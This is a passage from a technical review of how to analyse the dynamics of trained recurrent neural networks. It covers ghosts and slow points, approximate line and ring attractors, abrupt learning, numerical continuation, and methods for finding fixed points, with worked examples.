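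The guarantee also applies only while the data are guiding the network. After training, the network runs alone, without the factor 1 − α. Doya (1991), in *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed a similar problem in networks that learned a rhythm while receiving it as input. Even if such a network learns to output the rhythm perfectly, the rhythm may be unstable when the network runs on its own output. An analyst therefore has to examine the free-running network separately, even if training was smooth.

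Avoiding every bifurcation would be a poor goal for many tasks. Pascanu and colleagues note that a penalty strong enough to keep the recurrent weights small prevents exploding gradients but leaves the network with a single attractor at the origin, so stored information fades exponentially. The self-exciting unit needs a weight above 1 to hold two memories, so a unit that starts with a smaller weight has to pass through a bifurcation to acquire them. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) finds that, in a network that stores memories as attractors, bifurcations during learning created the memories but also produced spurious ones and erased old ones.

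*Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) studies abrupt changes in what a network can compute without assuming that a bifurcation causes each of them. Gradients became unstable during these changes, but the changes eventually helped training, and encouraging them helped networks learn useful attractors faster.

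## Slow points, ghosts and apparent line attractors

After a stable fixed point and a saddle merge and disappear, the network still moves slowly through the region where they were. Researchers call this region a ghost. A search that minimizes speed finds ghosts as readily as fixed points. The eigenvalues at a ghost can look like those at an attractor that holds a lasting memory, but the network's state eventually leaves the ghost.

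### The drift term at a slow point

Sussillo and Barak illustrate a ghost with two equations:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

For negative a, the system has a stable fixed point and a saddle, at x₁ = x₂ = ½ ± √(−a). They merge at a = 0. For positive a there is no fixed point, but the speed still has a minimum, at (½, ½ + a/2). The velocity there is −a/2 along each axis, and the Jacobian is

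[[−1, 1], [1, −1]]

Its eigenvalues are 0, along the direction (1, 1), and −2, along (1, −1). (Sussillo and Barak print the second one as −√2, but the two have to add up to −2, the sum of the diagonal entries.)

At a fixed point, an eigenvalue of 0 means that a deviation along that direction persists forever in the linear system. But the linear model at the ghost also contains the constant term F(x*), which moves the state along (1, 1) at a steady speed. An analyst who drops this term and looks only at the eigenvalues will conclude that the network holds a memory permanently, when the state only slows down temporarily near the ghost.

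The zero eigenvalue also follows from searching for minima of q. At a minimum, the gradient of q, F′(x*)ᵀ F(x*), is zero. If the velocity F(x*) is not zero, the Jacobian F′(x*) must therefore have an eigenvalue of exactly 0. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, add that the velocity is the corresponding left eigenvector. Any ghost that the optimizer locates precisely thus has a zero eigenvalue, regardless of how long the state stays nearby.

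### How long a state stays near a ghost

The quadratic term determines how long the slowdown lasts. In the two-equation example, let s be the sum of the two variables' deviations from ½. Adding the equations gives ds/dt = −a − (x₁ − ½)². The eigenvalue of −2 keeps the two deviations nearly equal, so each is about s/2, and

ds/dt ≈ −(a + s²/4)

Close to any typical ghost, motion along the slow direction has this form. With a leftover speed a, a curvature coefficient m and s measured in the direction of motion, it is ds/dt = a + m s². The time to pass from far on one side to far on the other is

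∫ ds / (a + m s²) = [arctan(s √(m/a)) / √(am)] = π / √(am)

because the arctangent runs from −π/2 to π/2. The state spends half of this time within a distance √(a/m) of the slowest point. A state that starts at the slowest point needs only half the passage time to leave.

For a = 0.01 in the two-equation example, m is ¼ and the passage takes about 63 units of time. Moving s from 1 to −1 takes about 55. The linear model with its constant predicts 200 for the same move, because it keeps the state at its slowest speed throughout. Without the constant, the model predicts that the state never reaches −1.

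A ghost is easy to mistake for a memory, as the self-exciting unit with weight 2 shows. This unit loses its upper stable state when the input falls below −0.533. Close to that input, its slowest point is at x = 0.881, where m is 0.707.

| Input beyond the critical value | Time to pass the ghost | Time to leave from the slowest point | Movement in the first 10 time constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37 | 19 | 0.13 |
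| 0.001 | 118 | 59 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 374 | 187 | 0.001 |

In every row, the eigenvalue at the slowest point is 0 and the unit ends up in its lower state, at about −2.5. In an experiment lasting 10 time constants, the unit in the second row would look like a good memory. It has moved by only 0.15 after 50 time constants but leaves the slow region before 60, so the early drift gives little warning of the jump.

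Because of the square root, moving the input ten times closer to the critical value makes the passage only about three times longer. For the passage to last 1,000 time constants, the input must be within 0.000014 of the critical value.

### The cutoff for calling a state slow

In the first row of the table, the unit's slowest state has q = 0.00005. Sussillo and Barak counted states with q up to 0.0001 as slow points in the network that averages its last two pulses. The unit's slowest state would count as a slow point by that threshold, even though the unit leaves it within 19 time constants.

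Sussillo and Barak used different cutoffs for different purposes. A cutoff of q corresponds to a maximum speed of √(2q), so we can calculate how far the state would move at that speed during the longest gap between pulses, 30 seconds.

| Purpose | Cutoff for q | Greatest speed per second | Movement in 30 seconds at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the sheet of slow points | 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 | 0.42 |
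| Starting long simulations | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00045 | 0.013 |
| Building linear systems | just below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000014 | 0.0004 |

The last cutoff was a compromise, because a stricter one would have improved each linear system but covered less of the sheet.

At each slow point, the network had two eigenvalues near zero and 98 directions of fast decay, as it would on a true plane of fixed points. But the search found only two fixed points among the slow points. One attracted states along both directions of the sheet, and the second attracted them along one direction and repelled them along the other. When Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds from many slow points, the state drifted across the sheet in a pattern organized by these two points. An ordinary trial lasts about 30 seconds, too short for most of this drift to matter.

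Even the two fixed points might be ghosts. Their q was about 10⁻²¹, which Sussillo and Barak consider too small for the distinction to matter in practice. This is reasonable for any realistic trial, since the corresponding speed is below 10⁻¹⁰ per second.

A cutoff for q is easier to defend when it comes from a duration and a tolerable error. For example, the state will move no more than 0.01 in 30 seconds if its speed stays below 0.00033, which corresponds to a q below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The speed must stay below this limit along the state's whole path during that time, because a ghost is slow only in the middle.

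### Lines and rings of fixed points

A continuous attractor is an unbroken line, ring or surface of fixed points. The network pulls nearby states onto the attractor but doesn't move them along it, so each position can store a different value. Neuroscientists have used such attractors to explain how brains hold an eye position, a heading direction or the evidence gathered so far for a decision.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give a simple example with two units that inhibit each other:

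dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point, since x₁ + x₂ = 1 makes both right-hand sides zero. Between the ends of the segment, the Jacobian is [[−1, −1], [−1, −1]], with eigenvalues 0 and −2. The eigenvalues at Sussillo and Barak's ghost are the same, so we can't use them to distinguish a line of fixed points from a place the state is passing through.

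Almost any change to the network destroys the line. Suppose both inhibitory weights change from −1 to −w. Along the former line, the difference D = x₁ − x₂ then follows

dD/dt = (w − 1) D

If w is 0.99, every stored value decays toward D = 0 with a time constant of 100. If w is 1.01, D = 0 becomes a saddle and every other value moves to one of the two ends.

A change in the constant inputs is harder to detect. If they change from 1 and 1 to 1.001 and 0.999, D increases at a constant rate of 0.002, and the state slides from one end to the other in about 1,000 units of time. The Jacobian along the way still has eigenvalues 0 and −2, exactly as before, but there are no fixed points left between the ends.

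Ságodi and colleagues found that when all four weights change by small random amounts, each end of the line keeps a stable point with probability ½, depending only on the outgoing weights of the unit active there. With probability ¼, both ends keep one and a saddle separates them. With probability ¾, a single stable fixed point remains, either at one end or, if neither end keeps one, somewhere in between. The line itself survives only for special combinations of changes, which have probability zero.

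### The slow curve that survives

Although the fixed points disappear, the curve they formed remains. Ságodi and colleagues explain this with the persistent manifold theorem, which goes back to Neil Fenichel. Suppose a smooth network has a continuous attractor of finite extent that pulls in nearby states at rates that stay above some positive minimum everywhere along it. After any sufficiently small change to the network's rule, a curve or surface of the same shape still exists close to the old one. It still attracts nearby states, and a state on it can leave only through an edge. The state can now drift along it at a speed proportional to the size of the change.

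This kind of curve or surface is called a slow manifold. The theorem doesn't quantify "sufficiently small" or determine where the drift leads. On a ring, there are typically either equal numbers of alternating stable points and saddles, or no fixed points, in which case the state circles the ring in a limit cycle.

The greatest drift speed limits the memory error. Averaged over all starting positions on the slow manifold, the distance between the state and its starting point after a time t is at most

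t × greatest drift speed on the manifold

With w = 0.99 in the two-unit example, D drifts at a speed of at most 0.01, so the error after 10 units of time is at most 0.1. The true average error is about 0.05. After 100 units, the limit is 1 and the average error is 0.32. After 1,000 units, the limit is 10, which is useless because D can only lie between −1 and 1.

Conversely, Ságodi and colleagues prove that if the greatest drift speed is η, some change of at most η to the velocity at each state turns the slow manifold into a true continuous attractor. The greatest drift speed therefore measures how far the network is from having a continuous attractor. But it may not be possible to produce this change by adjusting the network's weights.

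A published model of how fruit flies keep track of their heading has a six-sided ring of fixed points when built with six neurons. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, counting both stable points and saddles. The model could then hold between one and six headings indefinitely. Over a range of noise sizes, the number of headings depended on the pattern of the noise and not on its size, so weaker noise slowed the drift without adding headings.

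Other ring models never had a true ring. A standard model built from tanh units has as many stable points as units. Some models form a perfect ring only with infinitely many units. In finite versions of one such model, Ságodi and colleagues found 4, 8 or 12 fixed points, or a limit cycle.

Local linear systems can show strong attraction toward a ring at its fixed points even when the ring does not attract states in between. Ságodi and colleagues tested this with a method that chooses a network's weights so that it has given fixed points with given eigenvalues. They placed three fixed points on a ring in a 10-unit network and required strong attraction toward the ring at each. The network did contain a ring that states could travel along, but states on the ring typically moved away from it when displaced by only 0.00001 in a random direction. Displacements a thousand times larger died out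 as long as they stayed within the plane of the ring.

### Trained networks during and after the trial

Ságodi and colleagues also trained networks of five types, with 64, 128 or 256 units, on two tasks involving an angle. In one, the network received an angular velocity for 256 steps and had to track the resulting direction. In the other, it had to remember a target on a circle for between 50 and 400 steps. They added noise to the units' activity during training.

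All the solutions had a slow manifold that matched the circle of possible angles. Most were rings with alternating stable points and saddles. In a less common solution, the state circled quickly in directions that barely affected the output, while the stored angle changed slowly. Along the rings, the largest eigenvalue stayed close to zero and was well separated from the second largest. This separation supports the idea of a slow curve with fast attraction toward it, but an eigenvalue so close to zero cannot show where the stored angle will end up.

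In the velocity task, the networks' errors at 256 steps stayed below the limit set by the drift speed. Networks that performed equally well at 256 steps later had very different errors. A stored angle eventually moves to a stable point, so the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. With four evenly spaced stable points, the final error would average 22.5 degrees and could reach 45, while with sixteen it would average about 6. If the ring is a limit cycle, the state keeps rotating and the error can reach 180 degrees.

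These results don't show that every network that remembers an angle has a slow ring. Ságodi and colleagues say that their theory does not rule out solutions far from any continuous attractor, and they analyzed the long-run behavior only of networks that had learned the task well. Training with noise also favored networks that pull states back to the ring. They found the rings by keeping the parts of simulated trajectories that fell below a speed threshold, so their method also relies on a cutoff.

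### Two well-known networks reinterpreted

The best-known example of a line attractor in a trained network comes from a decision task that Mante and colleagues published in 2013. Monkeys saw moving colored dots, and a context cue indicated whether to judge their motion or color. Recurrent networks trained on the same task receive two sensory inputs and a context signal, and must report the sign of the relevant input. In the standard explanation, the network has a line of slow points with a stable fixed point for each choice. Sensory input pushes the state along the line, and the direction of the push determines the choice.

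Marraffa and colleagues reanalyzed a 100-unit network trained on this task and found a different mechanism. When the sensory inputs are off, the network has a stable fixed point near the state where trials begin. Nearby states move quickly onto a curve through this point, called the slowest spectral submanifold, then drift slowly along it toward the point. On this reading, the slow points in the line attractor are places along the curve where the network is still approaching the fixed point, so a value stored as a position on the curve would slowly fade.

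When the inputs are on, the curve has a stable point for each choice and an unstable point between them that separates their basins of attraction. Changing the relevant input moves the unstable point along the curve so that the starting state lies in the basin of the correct choice. The network then settles at the stable point for that choice.

The evidence against the standard explanation comes from a relevant input of 0.036, where the input's projection onto the curve pointed toward the wrong choice but the network still made the right one. So the direction of that projection doesn't determine the choice in this network. How strongly this result counts against the standard explanation depends on how the projection was computed, because in a non-normal network the push computed with the left eigenvector can differ even in sign from what the angle between the input and the curve suggests.

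Stopping the sensory input partway through a trial could separate the two explanations more clearly. A true line attractor would hold the state where it was when the input stopped. The network that Marraffa and colleagues describe would bring the state back toward the central fixed point, or on to one of the choices if it had already crossed into that choice's basin.

The change between the two regimes happens close to zero input. Marraffa and colleagues varied the relevant input from −0.15 to 0.15 and found four saddle-node bifurcations, all between about −0.015 and 0.020. Two of them each created a stable and an unstable point, and the other two each destroyed such a pair. The two choice points existed throughout. The weakest training stimuli, −0.009 and 0.009, fall inside this narrower range, where the arrangement of basins changes most. The attracting curve persisted across the full input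 range despite the bifurcations, as the theory of persistent manifolds would suggest.

Marraffa and colleagues also reanalyzed a 256-unit direction-memory network from Driscoll and colleagues, who had described its slow points as a ring attractor. In the new analysis, the ring is a loop with one stable point and one unstable point. A trajectory runs along each side of the loop from the unstable point to the stable one. The loop attracts nearby states and persists under small changes to the network. Given enough time, though, every stored direction except the one at the unstable point would end at the stable point.

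The count of two fixed points is less certain than the existence of a slow loop. Marraffa and colleagues found the unstable point on the loop by solving a cubic model fitted to simulated trajectories. Two cubic equations in two variables have at most nine isolated solutions, so the model could not have represented a ring with more than nine isolated fixed points. A dense search for fixed points of the full network around the loop would give a more reliable count.

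### Whether the idealization is still useful

Ságodi et al. and Marraffa et al. agree that exact continuous attractors don't survive small changes, but that an attracting slow curve does. They disagree about whether "line attractor" and "ring attractor" are still good explanations of what the network does.

Ságodi and colleagues argue that a slow ring can be treated as a continuous attractor, provided the drift is slow compared with the task. A drift that takes 1,000 seconds has little effect on a memory held for a few tens of seconds. They also point out that the number of fixed points varies widely among networks that behave alike, so the slow ring describes what these networks have in common better than a list of their fixed points. Sussillo and Barak note that few realistic tasks require infinite memory, and that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one.

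Sussillo and Barak's best evidence is a test of the moving-average network. They added random noise to its recurrent weights at levels from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, made 50 altered networks at each level and ran each on 1,000 examples. At a noise level of 0.006, which they describe as large, the mean squared error stayed below 0.01. The sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, although the network's state moved faster at every point on it and a fixed point had appeared away from the sheet.

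The result supports the idealization, but the network became much less accurate. Its original mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a typical output error of about 0.0003. The limit of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. A network that always output zero would have a mean squared error of about 0.17, so the altered network still performed most of the computation. The main problem was drift, as the theory predicts, and it would have had more time to accumulate if the gaps between pulses had been longer than 30 seconds.

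Marraffa and colleagues object that slow points depend on a subjectively chosen threshold and that linearizing around them is not valid. The second objection is too broad, because linearization can be valid if the analyst keeps the constant term and checks that the quadratic term is small. But the objection is correct along the slow direction at an exact ghost, where the linear term is zero and the quadratic term determines when the state leaves.

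Their decision network is a more serious problem for the idealization than either objection. In the memory network, the ring attractor and the loop predict nearly the same behavior during a trial and differ only later, so a time limit is enough to reconcile them. In the decision network, the standard explanation and the new one already differ within the trial, over how the input determines the choice. Slow drift alone doesn't make the line attractor a good explanation there. The analyst also has to check what the network does while the input is on.

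The idealization is also hard to test on brains. Ságodi and colleagues note that slow changes in recorded activity during a memory delay don't necessarily contradict a continuous attractor, since an approximate one would drift too. They suggest testing the hypothesis by perturbing the activity instead. A push away from the curve should die out quickly, while a push along it should change the memory and last for the duration of the task.

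### Ghosts in abrupt learning

Some networks solve a timing task by using a ghost as a delay. Dinc and colleagues studied how training produces such a ghost in a task where the output must stay at 0 for a time T and then switch to 1 for an equally long period. They define a ghost as a slow point where every direction other than the slow one attracts, so that surrounding states funnel into a narrow passage.

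With suitable scaling, the motion through the passage is

dκ/dt = r + κ²

where κ is the position along it and r is the only parameter that training adjusts. A state that starts at κ = 0 leaves after π/(2√r), half the full passage time. The ideal value is therefore r* = π²/(4T²). If r is larger, the output switches too early, and the error is the difference between T and the actual switching time.

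When r starts well above r*, the error changes slowly at first, because the state leaves early for a wide range of r. The error then falls steeply as r approaches r*. In a simulation with T = 100 that started at 10r*, the error dropped abruptly after about 1,500 updates. This drop occurred without a bifurcation, which would have required r to pass zero, because r stayed positive throughout training.

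The same steepness can also end learning. If an update takes r below r*/4, the output doesn't switch until after the trial ends. Small changes to r then have no effect on the error, and the gradient is zero. Dinc and colleagues call this region a no-learning zone. It begins before the bifurcation, while the passage is still open. To avoid being thrown into it from the optimum, the learning rate has to stay below

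3π⁴ / (32 T⁵)

This is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100, and doubling the delay reduces it by a factor of 32.

The formula is exact only for this one-variable model with an output that switches instantly, but the same behavior appeared in a 100-unit network whose connections were restricted so that one variable describes its dynamics. The network had one fixed point after every round of training, and the ghost formed away from it without a bifurcation. At a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation occurred and the network stopped learning. In a further experiment, 48 of 100 such networks ended in a no-learning zone. They recovered after Dinc and colleagues made the output switch more gradually, which restored a nonzero gradient.

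Networks with more freedom relied only partly on ghosts. One network had to remember which of two cues it had received and respond after a delay. Its first sudden improvement came when a bifurcation created two attractors, and its second when two ghosts appeared and delayed the responses. An unrestricted network trained on the same task used a ghost to delay its response to one cue and a long curved trajectory to delay its response to the other. A search for slow points would have explained the delay for only one of the cues. These were single examples, so they don't show how often trained networks rely on ghosts.

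### Slow points or a limit cycle

A network can also produce a delay if its state travels around a loop. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks on delayed-response tasks and found two main mechanisms. In some networks, the state moved slowly past a line or surface of slow points before the response. In others, it followed a limit cycle and reached the response-triggering part of the loop at the right time.

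During the trial, both mechanisms gave the same responses, and the neurons in both became active in sequence. They differed only after the trial, when networks with slow points settled into a constant state and networks with a limit cycle repeated the sequence. A researcher who recorded only during the trial could easily mistake one mechanism for the other.

Task details affected which mechanism the networks learned. Longer delays favored limit cycles, as did adding a short period after the response in which the output had to return to zero. With that period added, the large-scale experiments produced no slow-point solutions, even though the memory requirement was the same.

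The learning rate also mattered. In simplified models, the highest usable learning rate falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay for slow points, but only with the second to third power for limit cycles. At a given learning rate, training can therefore reach a limit cycle for delays that are too long for it to tune a slow passage. Kurtkaya and colleagues also observed one network that first solved the task with a line of slow points, which then bent into a curve and was finally replaced by a limit cycle.

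## Following and finding all fixed points

Numerical continuation follows each known fixed point step by step as an input or weight changes. Finding all the fixed points is harder, and researchers can guarantee a complete list only for certain kinds of network.

### Following a fixed point step by step

Let F(x, p) be the velocity of the state x when an input or weight has the value p. Continuation starts from a known fixed point at one value of p and repeats the following steps.

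1. Predict. Compute the direction in which the fixed point moves as p changes, and take a small step along it.
2. Correct the guess with Newton's method. Linearize F at the guess, find the state where the linearized velocity is zero, and repeat from that state until the true velocity is zero to numerical precision.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the corrected point. If a real part has changed sign since the last step, there is a bifurcation in between.
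4. Start the next round from the new point.

Datseris, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis*, date the main ideas to the 1970s and 1980s, when they led to the widely used program AUTO.

The self-exciting unit with weight 2, dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + b, has its upper stable state at 1.915 when b = 0. If we lower b to −0.2, the prediction step gives 1.675, where the velocity is −0.011. One Newton correction moves the guess to 1.661, where the velocity is −0.00005. The prediction step uses the same linear formula that became increasingly inaccurate when we applied it from b = 0 to distant inputs. Continuation applies it only over short distances and corrects the result each time, so the errors don't build up.

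Another step of the same size reaches b = −0.4, where the state is 1.35. The next step, to b = −0.6, fails because the upper state no longer exists there. The prediction is 0.97, and Newton's method then jumps to 0.34, 0.70, 1.04 and 0.65 without settling. Smaller steps only delay the failure, because both the prediction and the correction divide by the Jacobian, which is zero at b = −0.533, where the stable and unstable states meet in a saddle-node bifurcation (also called a fold).

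### Getting past a fold

The curve of fixed points continues past the fold. It follows b = x − 2 tanh(x), a smooth S-shaped curve that turns back on itself, so b starts to rise again. The method fails because it uses b to measure progress along the curve, and b stops changing at the fold.

The remedy is to treat b as an unknown too, and to require that the new point lie a set distance s further along the tangent:

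F(x, b) = 0
z · [(x, b) − (x₀, b₀)] = s

Here (x₀, b₀) is the last point found and z is the tangent, scaled to length one. Newton's method now solves both equations together. At the fold, the matrix that it has to invert is

[[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

The Jacobian that caused the failure is the zero in the upper left corner, but the whole matrix is invertible. Mathematicians call the second equation a pseudo-arclength condition because it measures distance along the tangent instead of along the curve.

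With s = 0.3, the method gets past the fold in two steps:

| Step | Input b | State x | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.40 | 1.35 | −0.52 |
| 1 | −0.51 | 1.07 | −0.24 |
| 2 | −0.52 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.41 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

From step 2 onward, the points belong to the unstable state that separates the two basins of attraction. If we keep going, the curve passes through x = 0 at b = 0, turns again at b = 0.533 and continues along the lower stable state. A single run that starts at the upper state therefore finds all three fixed points at b = 0.

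Continuation can also follow the fold. The analyst adds the condition that the eigenvalue is zero, which fixes the fold's exact position, and then varies a second quantity, such as the unit's weight, to trace the whole boundary of the region with two stable states.

Beer mapped such boundaries for networks of one to four neurons whose outputs range from 0 to 1. The map for one neuron is complete. Its two folds meet at a weight of 4 and a constant input of −2, and there are no folds below that weight. For two neurons, Beer calculated the points where curves of different bifurcations meet, then used numerical continuation to trace curves of global bifurcations from those points. For four neurons, Beer worked out only the one kind of bifurcation that smaller networks don't have. A fully connected network has 6 weights and constant inputs in total with two neurons, 12 with three and 20 with four.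 With 100 neurons it has 10,100, which is too many to map completely.

### What a single branch leaves out

Continuation shows where a fixed point disappears and which unstable state it meets there, which a single linearization cannot show. It could also show whether Driscoll and colleagues' network really lost a fixed point between two tasks.

Continuation stays on the branch where it starts. An analyst who follows the origin in the earlier rotating system from c = 1 to c = 3 sees no change in its eigenvalues, although a stable loop appears at c = 2. To follow the loop, the analyst must first find it, then do a separate run with a method for cycles.

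The eigenvalues along a branch also describe only small perturbations. Datseris and colleagues study a three-variable model of a population of neurons in which one fixed point loses stability at a Hopf bifurcation. Well before the bifurcation, the point's basin of attraction has become so small that they consider it unstable for practical purposes, even though its eigenvalues still indicate stability.

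### The chance of missing a fixed point

The usual way to find fixed points is to minimize the network's speed from many starting states, a procedure that Golub (2018), in *FixedPointFinder*, made available as a software toolbox. Suppose that a share f of the possible starts lead to a particular point. The chance that n independent starts all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

With the 600 starts used for the 3-bit memory network, the search would have only a 0.2% chance of missing a point that attracts 1% of the minimizations. It would have a 55% chance of missing a point that attracts 0.1%, and reducing that chance to 0.2% would take about 6,000 starts. The fraction f is unknown for a point that hasn't been found, and it may be close to zero for points far from the states the network visits during its task.

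For some networks, topology provides a partial check on a list of fixed points. In a continuous-time tanh network, the leak dominates when activity is very large, so distant states all move inward. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem then implies that, if no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue, the points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The self-exciting unit satisfies this, with two stable points (zero unstable directions) and one unstable point (one unstable direction).

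The published list of fixed points for the 3-bit memory network doesn't satisfy the theorem. It has sixteen saddles with one unstable direction, but only ten points with an even number of unstable directions (eight attractors with none and two points with four). The theorem requires seventeen even points to go with sixteen odd ones, so the search must have missed at least seven. The missing points probably have two unstable directions, like some that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in similar networks. If the eight memories are the corners of a cube, such points would sit in the middle of the faces. They would matter little for flipping one bit at a time, but the theorem doesn't rule out that some of the missing points are extra attractors.

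A list that passes this check can still be incomplete, because a missing attractor and a missing saddle cancel in the count.

### Directional fibers

The S-shaped curve of the single unit suggests a more systematic search, since one run along it finds every fixed point. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, extend this idea to networks of any size. Their networks change at each step by

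f(v) = tanh(Wv) − v

where v is the state and W holds the weights. They choose a direction c in the state space and look for all the states where the change points along c, forward or backward:

f(v) = αc

The solutions form a curve called a directional fiber. Since f(v) is zero at a fixed point, every fixed point lies on every fiber, at α = 0. The search moves along the fiber using the same tangent steps and Newton corrections as above, and records a fixed point each time α passes through zero. The number α acts like an adjustable constant input. For the single unit, the fiber is the S-shaped curve.

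Two units that don't affect each other show how this works with more than one variable. Each has weight 2, and the second receives half as much input as the first. Without input, each unit has three fixed points, so the pair has nine. Suppose both units start in their upper states and we follow the curve toward negative input. The first unit passes through its upper, middle and lower states while the second stays in its upper one. The second unit then reaches its fold and moves to its middle state, the first unit passes back through its three states, and so on until the curve has passed through all nine combinations. If both units received the same input, they would reach their folds together and the tangent would no longer be unique, so we have to choose c to avoid such directions.

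A numerical search could also accidentally jump from one part of the fiber to another. When W is invertible, Katz and Reggia prevent this by calculating a step size at which Newton's method provably reaches the same point as moving continuously along the curve.

This guarantee covers the accuracy of the fixed points found, but the search can still miss others. On one 64-unit network, the search along a fiber found 694 fixed points that an existing solver missed, and that solver, which looks for minima of the speed, found 476 that the fiber search missed. The network therefore had at least 1,170 fixed points, and neither method came close to finding them all. Rounding errors make it hard to tell whether some candidates are truly fixed, but Katz and Reggia calculated that at most 86 such points could have affected the comparison.

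One reason a search can miss fixed points is that a fiber can have closed loops separate from the curve the search follows. A second search in a different direction may help, because its fiber contains the same fixed points but can connect them differently.

### Searching the regions of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is linear within each region of its state space, so in principle we can find every fixed point by solving the fixed-point equations for each region and checking whether the solution lies inside that region. A computer can check the million or so regions of a network with 20 ReLUs, but not the roughly 10³⁰ regions of a network with 100.

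SCYFI, the algorithm that Eisenmann and colleagues used to study bifurcations during training, avoids checking every region. It picks a region at random and solves for the fixed point. If the solution lies in another region, it is only a "virtual" fixed point, and the algorithm continues from that region. After a set number of attempts, it starts again from a new random region.

Here is an example with one variable:

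z(t) = 0.5 z(t−1) − 2 max(z(t−1), 0) + 1

For negative z the rule is 0.5z + 1, whose fixed point is 2. Since 2 is positive, this point is virtual, and the search moves to the positive region. The rule there is −1.5z + 1, which has a genuine fixed point at 0.4. This point is unstable because deviations grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step.

To find k-step cycles, the algorithm picks a sequence of k regions and solves for a state that returns to itself after passing through them. In the example, one positive and one negative region give a cycle between 0.86 and −0.29. A deviation from this cycle shrinks by a quarter every two steps, so the cycle is the attractor, and a search for fixed points alone would have missed it. In the 20-ReLU network trained on a cortical neuron's voltage, Eisenmann and colleagues found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponds to spiking. That network has about 10²³⁵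 possible sequences of 39 regions.

SCYFI was fast in tests. In two-variable networks, the number of attempts it took to find a cycle grew roughly in proportion to the cycle's length. Eisenmann and colleagues also built larger networks around one known fixed point. The number of attempts needed to find that point depended on the network's eigenvalues, but in cases they considered reasonable it grew far more slowly than the number of regions. These tests measured the time to find one fixed point or cycle, not all of them. With enough restarts the algorithm will almost surely find them all, but it doesn't indicate when it has done so.

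A stronger guarantee of speed holds when the norms of the network's weight matrices sum to at most one. If the sum is below one, though, any two states move closer together at every step, so the network has a single fixed point and no other attractors. The guarantee is of little help for networks that store several memories.

### Exact lists for low-rank networks

In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) found a class of networks for which an exhaustive search for fixed points is practical. They restrict the N × N weight matrix to a low rank R, which means all signals between units pass through only R independent patterns. Any other activity decays, so every fixed point lies in an R-dimensional space.

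For R = 2 this space is a plane. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in it, and N lines divide a plane into at most

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions. Three lines give at most 7 regions, and 128 lines give at most 8,257. The remaining combinations of active and inactive units, out of a possible 2¹²⁸, cannot occur on the plane.

The algorithm finds the regions by computing where each pair of lines crosses and listing the four regions around each crossing. It then solves for a fixed point in each region and checks that the solution lies there. For 128 units and rank 2, this takes at most about 16,400 systems of two equations, and the list of fixed points is guaranteed to be complete. The cost rises steeply with the rank:

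| Rank of a 128-unit ReLU network | Maximum number of regions to search |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8,257 |
| 3 | 349,633 |
| 5 | about 276 million |
| 10 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 128 (no restriction) | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Pals and colleagues used the exact method to test SCYFI on networks trained to remember one of eight angles. A 60-unit network of rank 2 had 17 fixed points, and SCYFI generally didn't find all of them with the same number of matrix inversions as the exact method. A 128-unit network of rank 2 also had 17 fixed points, and SCYFI didn't find all of them during the experiment, which included 20 independent runs.

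Pals and colleagues suspect that searches starting from random combinations of active units keep ending in the same few regions. SCYFI found more of the fixed points when they started its searches only in regions that the network can reach. They recommend using SCYFI with this restriction when the rank is too high for an exhaustive search, although it isn't guaranteed to find every fixed point.

Two networks are little evidence of how often SCYFI misses points in general. But they show that an incomplete search can look finished, because repeated runs keep returning points already found.

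The exact method works only on networks whose units have piecewise-linear responses and that were constrained to low rank during training. Some of the networks that Pals and colleagues fitted to brain recordings had 512 units, rank 3 and two switching points per unit, which gives up to 178 million regions. The method also finds only fixed points, so a network may have a stable cycle that even a complete list leaves out.

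### Tracking all the attractors at once

Datseris and colleagues propose global continuation, which tracks several attractors and their basin sizes together but does not track unstable states. It uses a basin map, a procedure that runs the network from a starting state and returns a label for the attractor it reaches. One version divides the state space into small cells and identifies an attractor when the state keeps returning to the same cells. Another summarizes the end of each run with statistics, such as the mean and fluctuation size, and groups runs with similar values.

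The procedure then repeats a loop:

1. At the first parameter value, run the network from many sampled states and record the attractors. The share of states that end at each attractor is its basin fraction.
2. Seed the next round with a few states taken from each attractor.
3. Change the parameter slightly, and run the network from these seeds together with a new set of sampled states.
4. Match each attractor to the most similar one from the previous value, usually the nearest. An attractor without a match gets a new label.

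The seeds keep the search from losing an attractor whose basin has become very small. The analyst can vary the parameter along any path, including one that changes several inputs and weights together, and the search continues through any bifurcations along the way.

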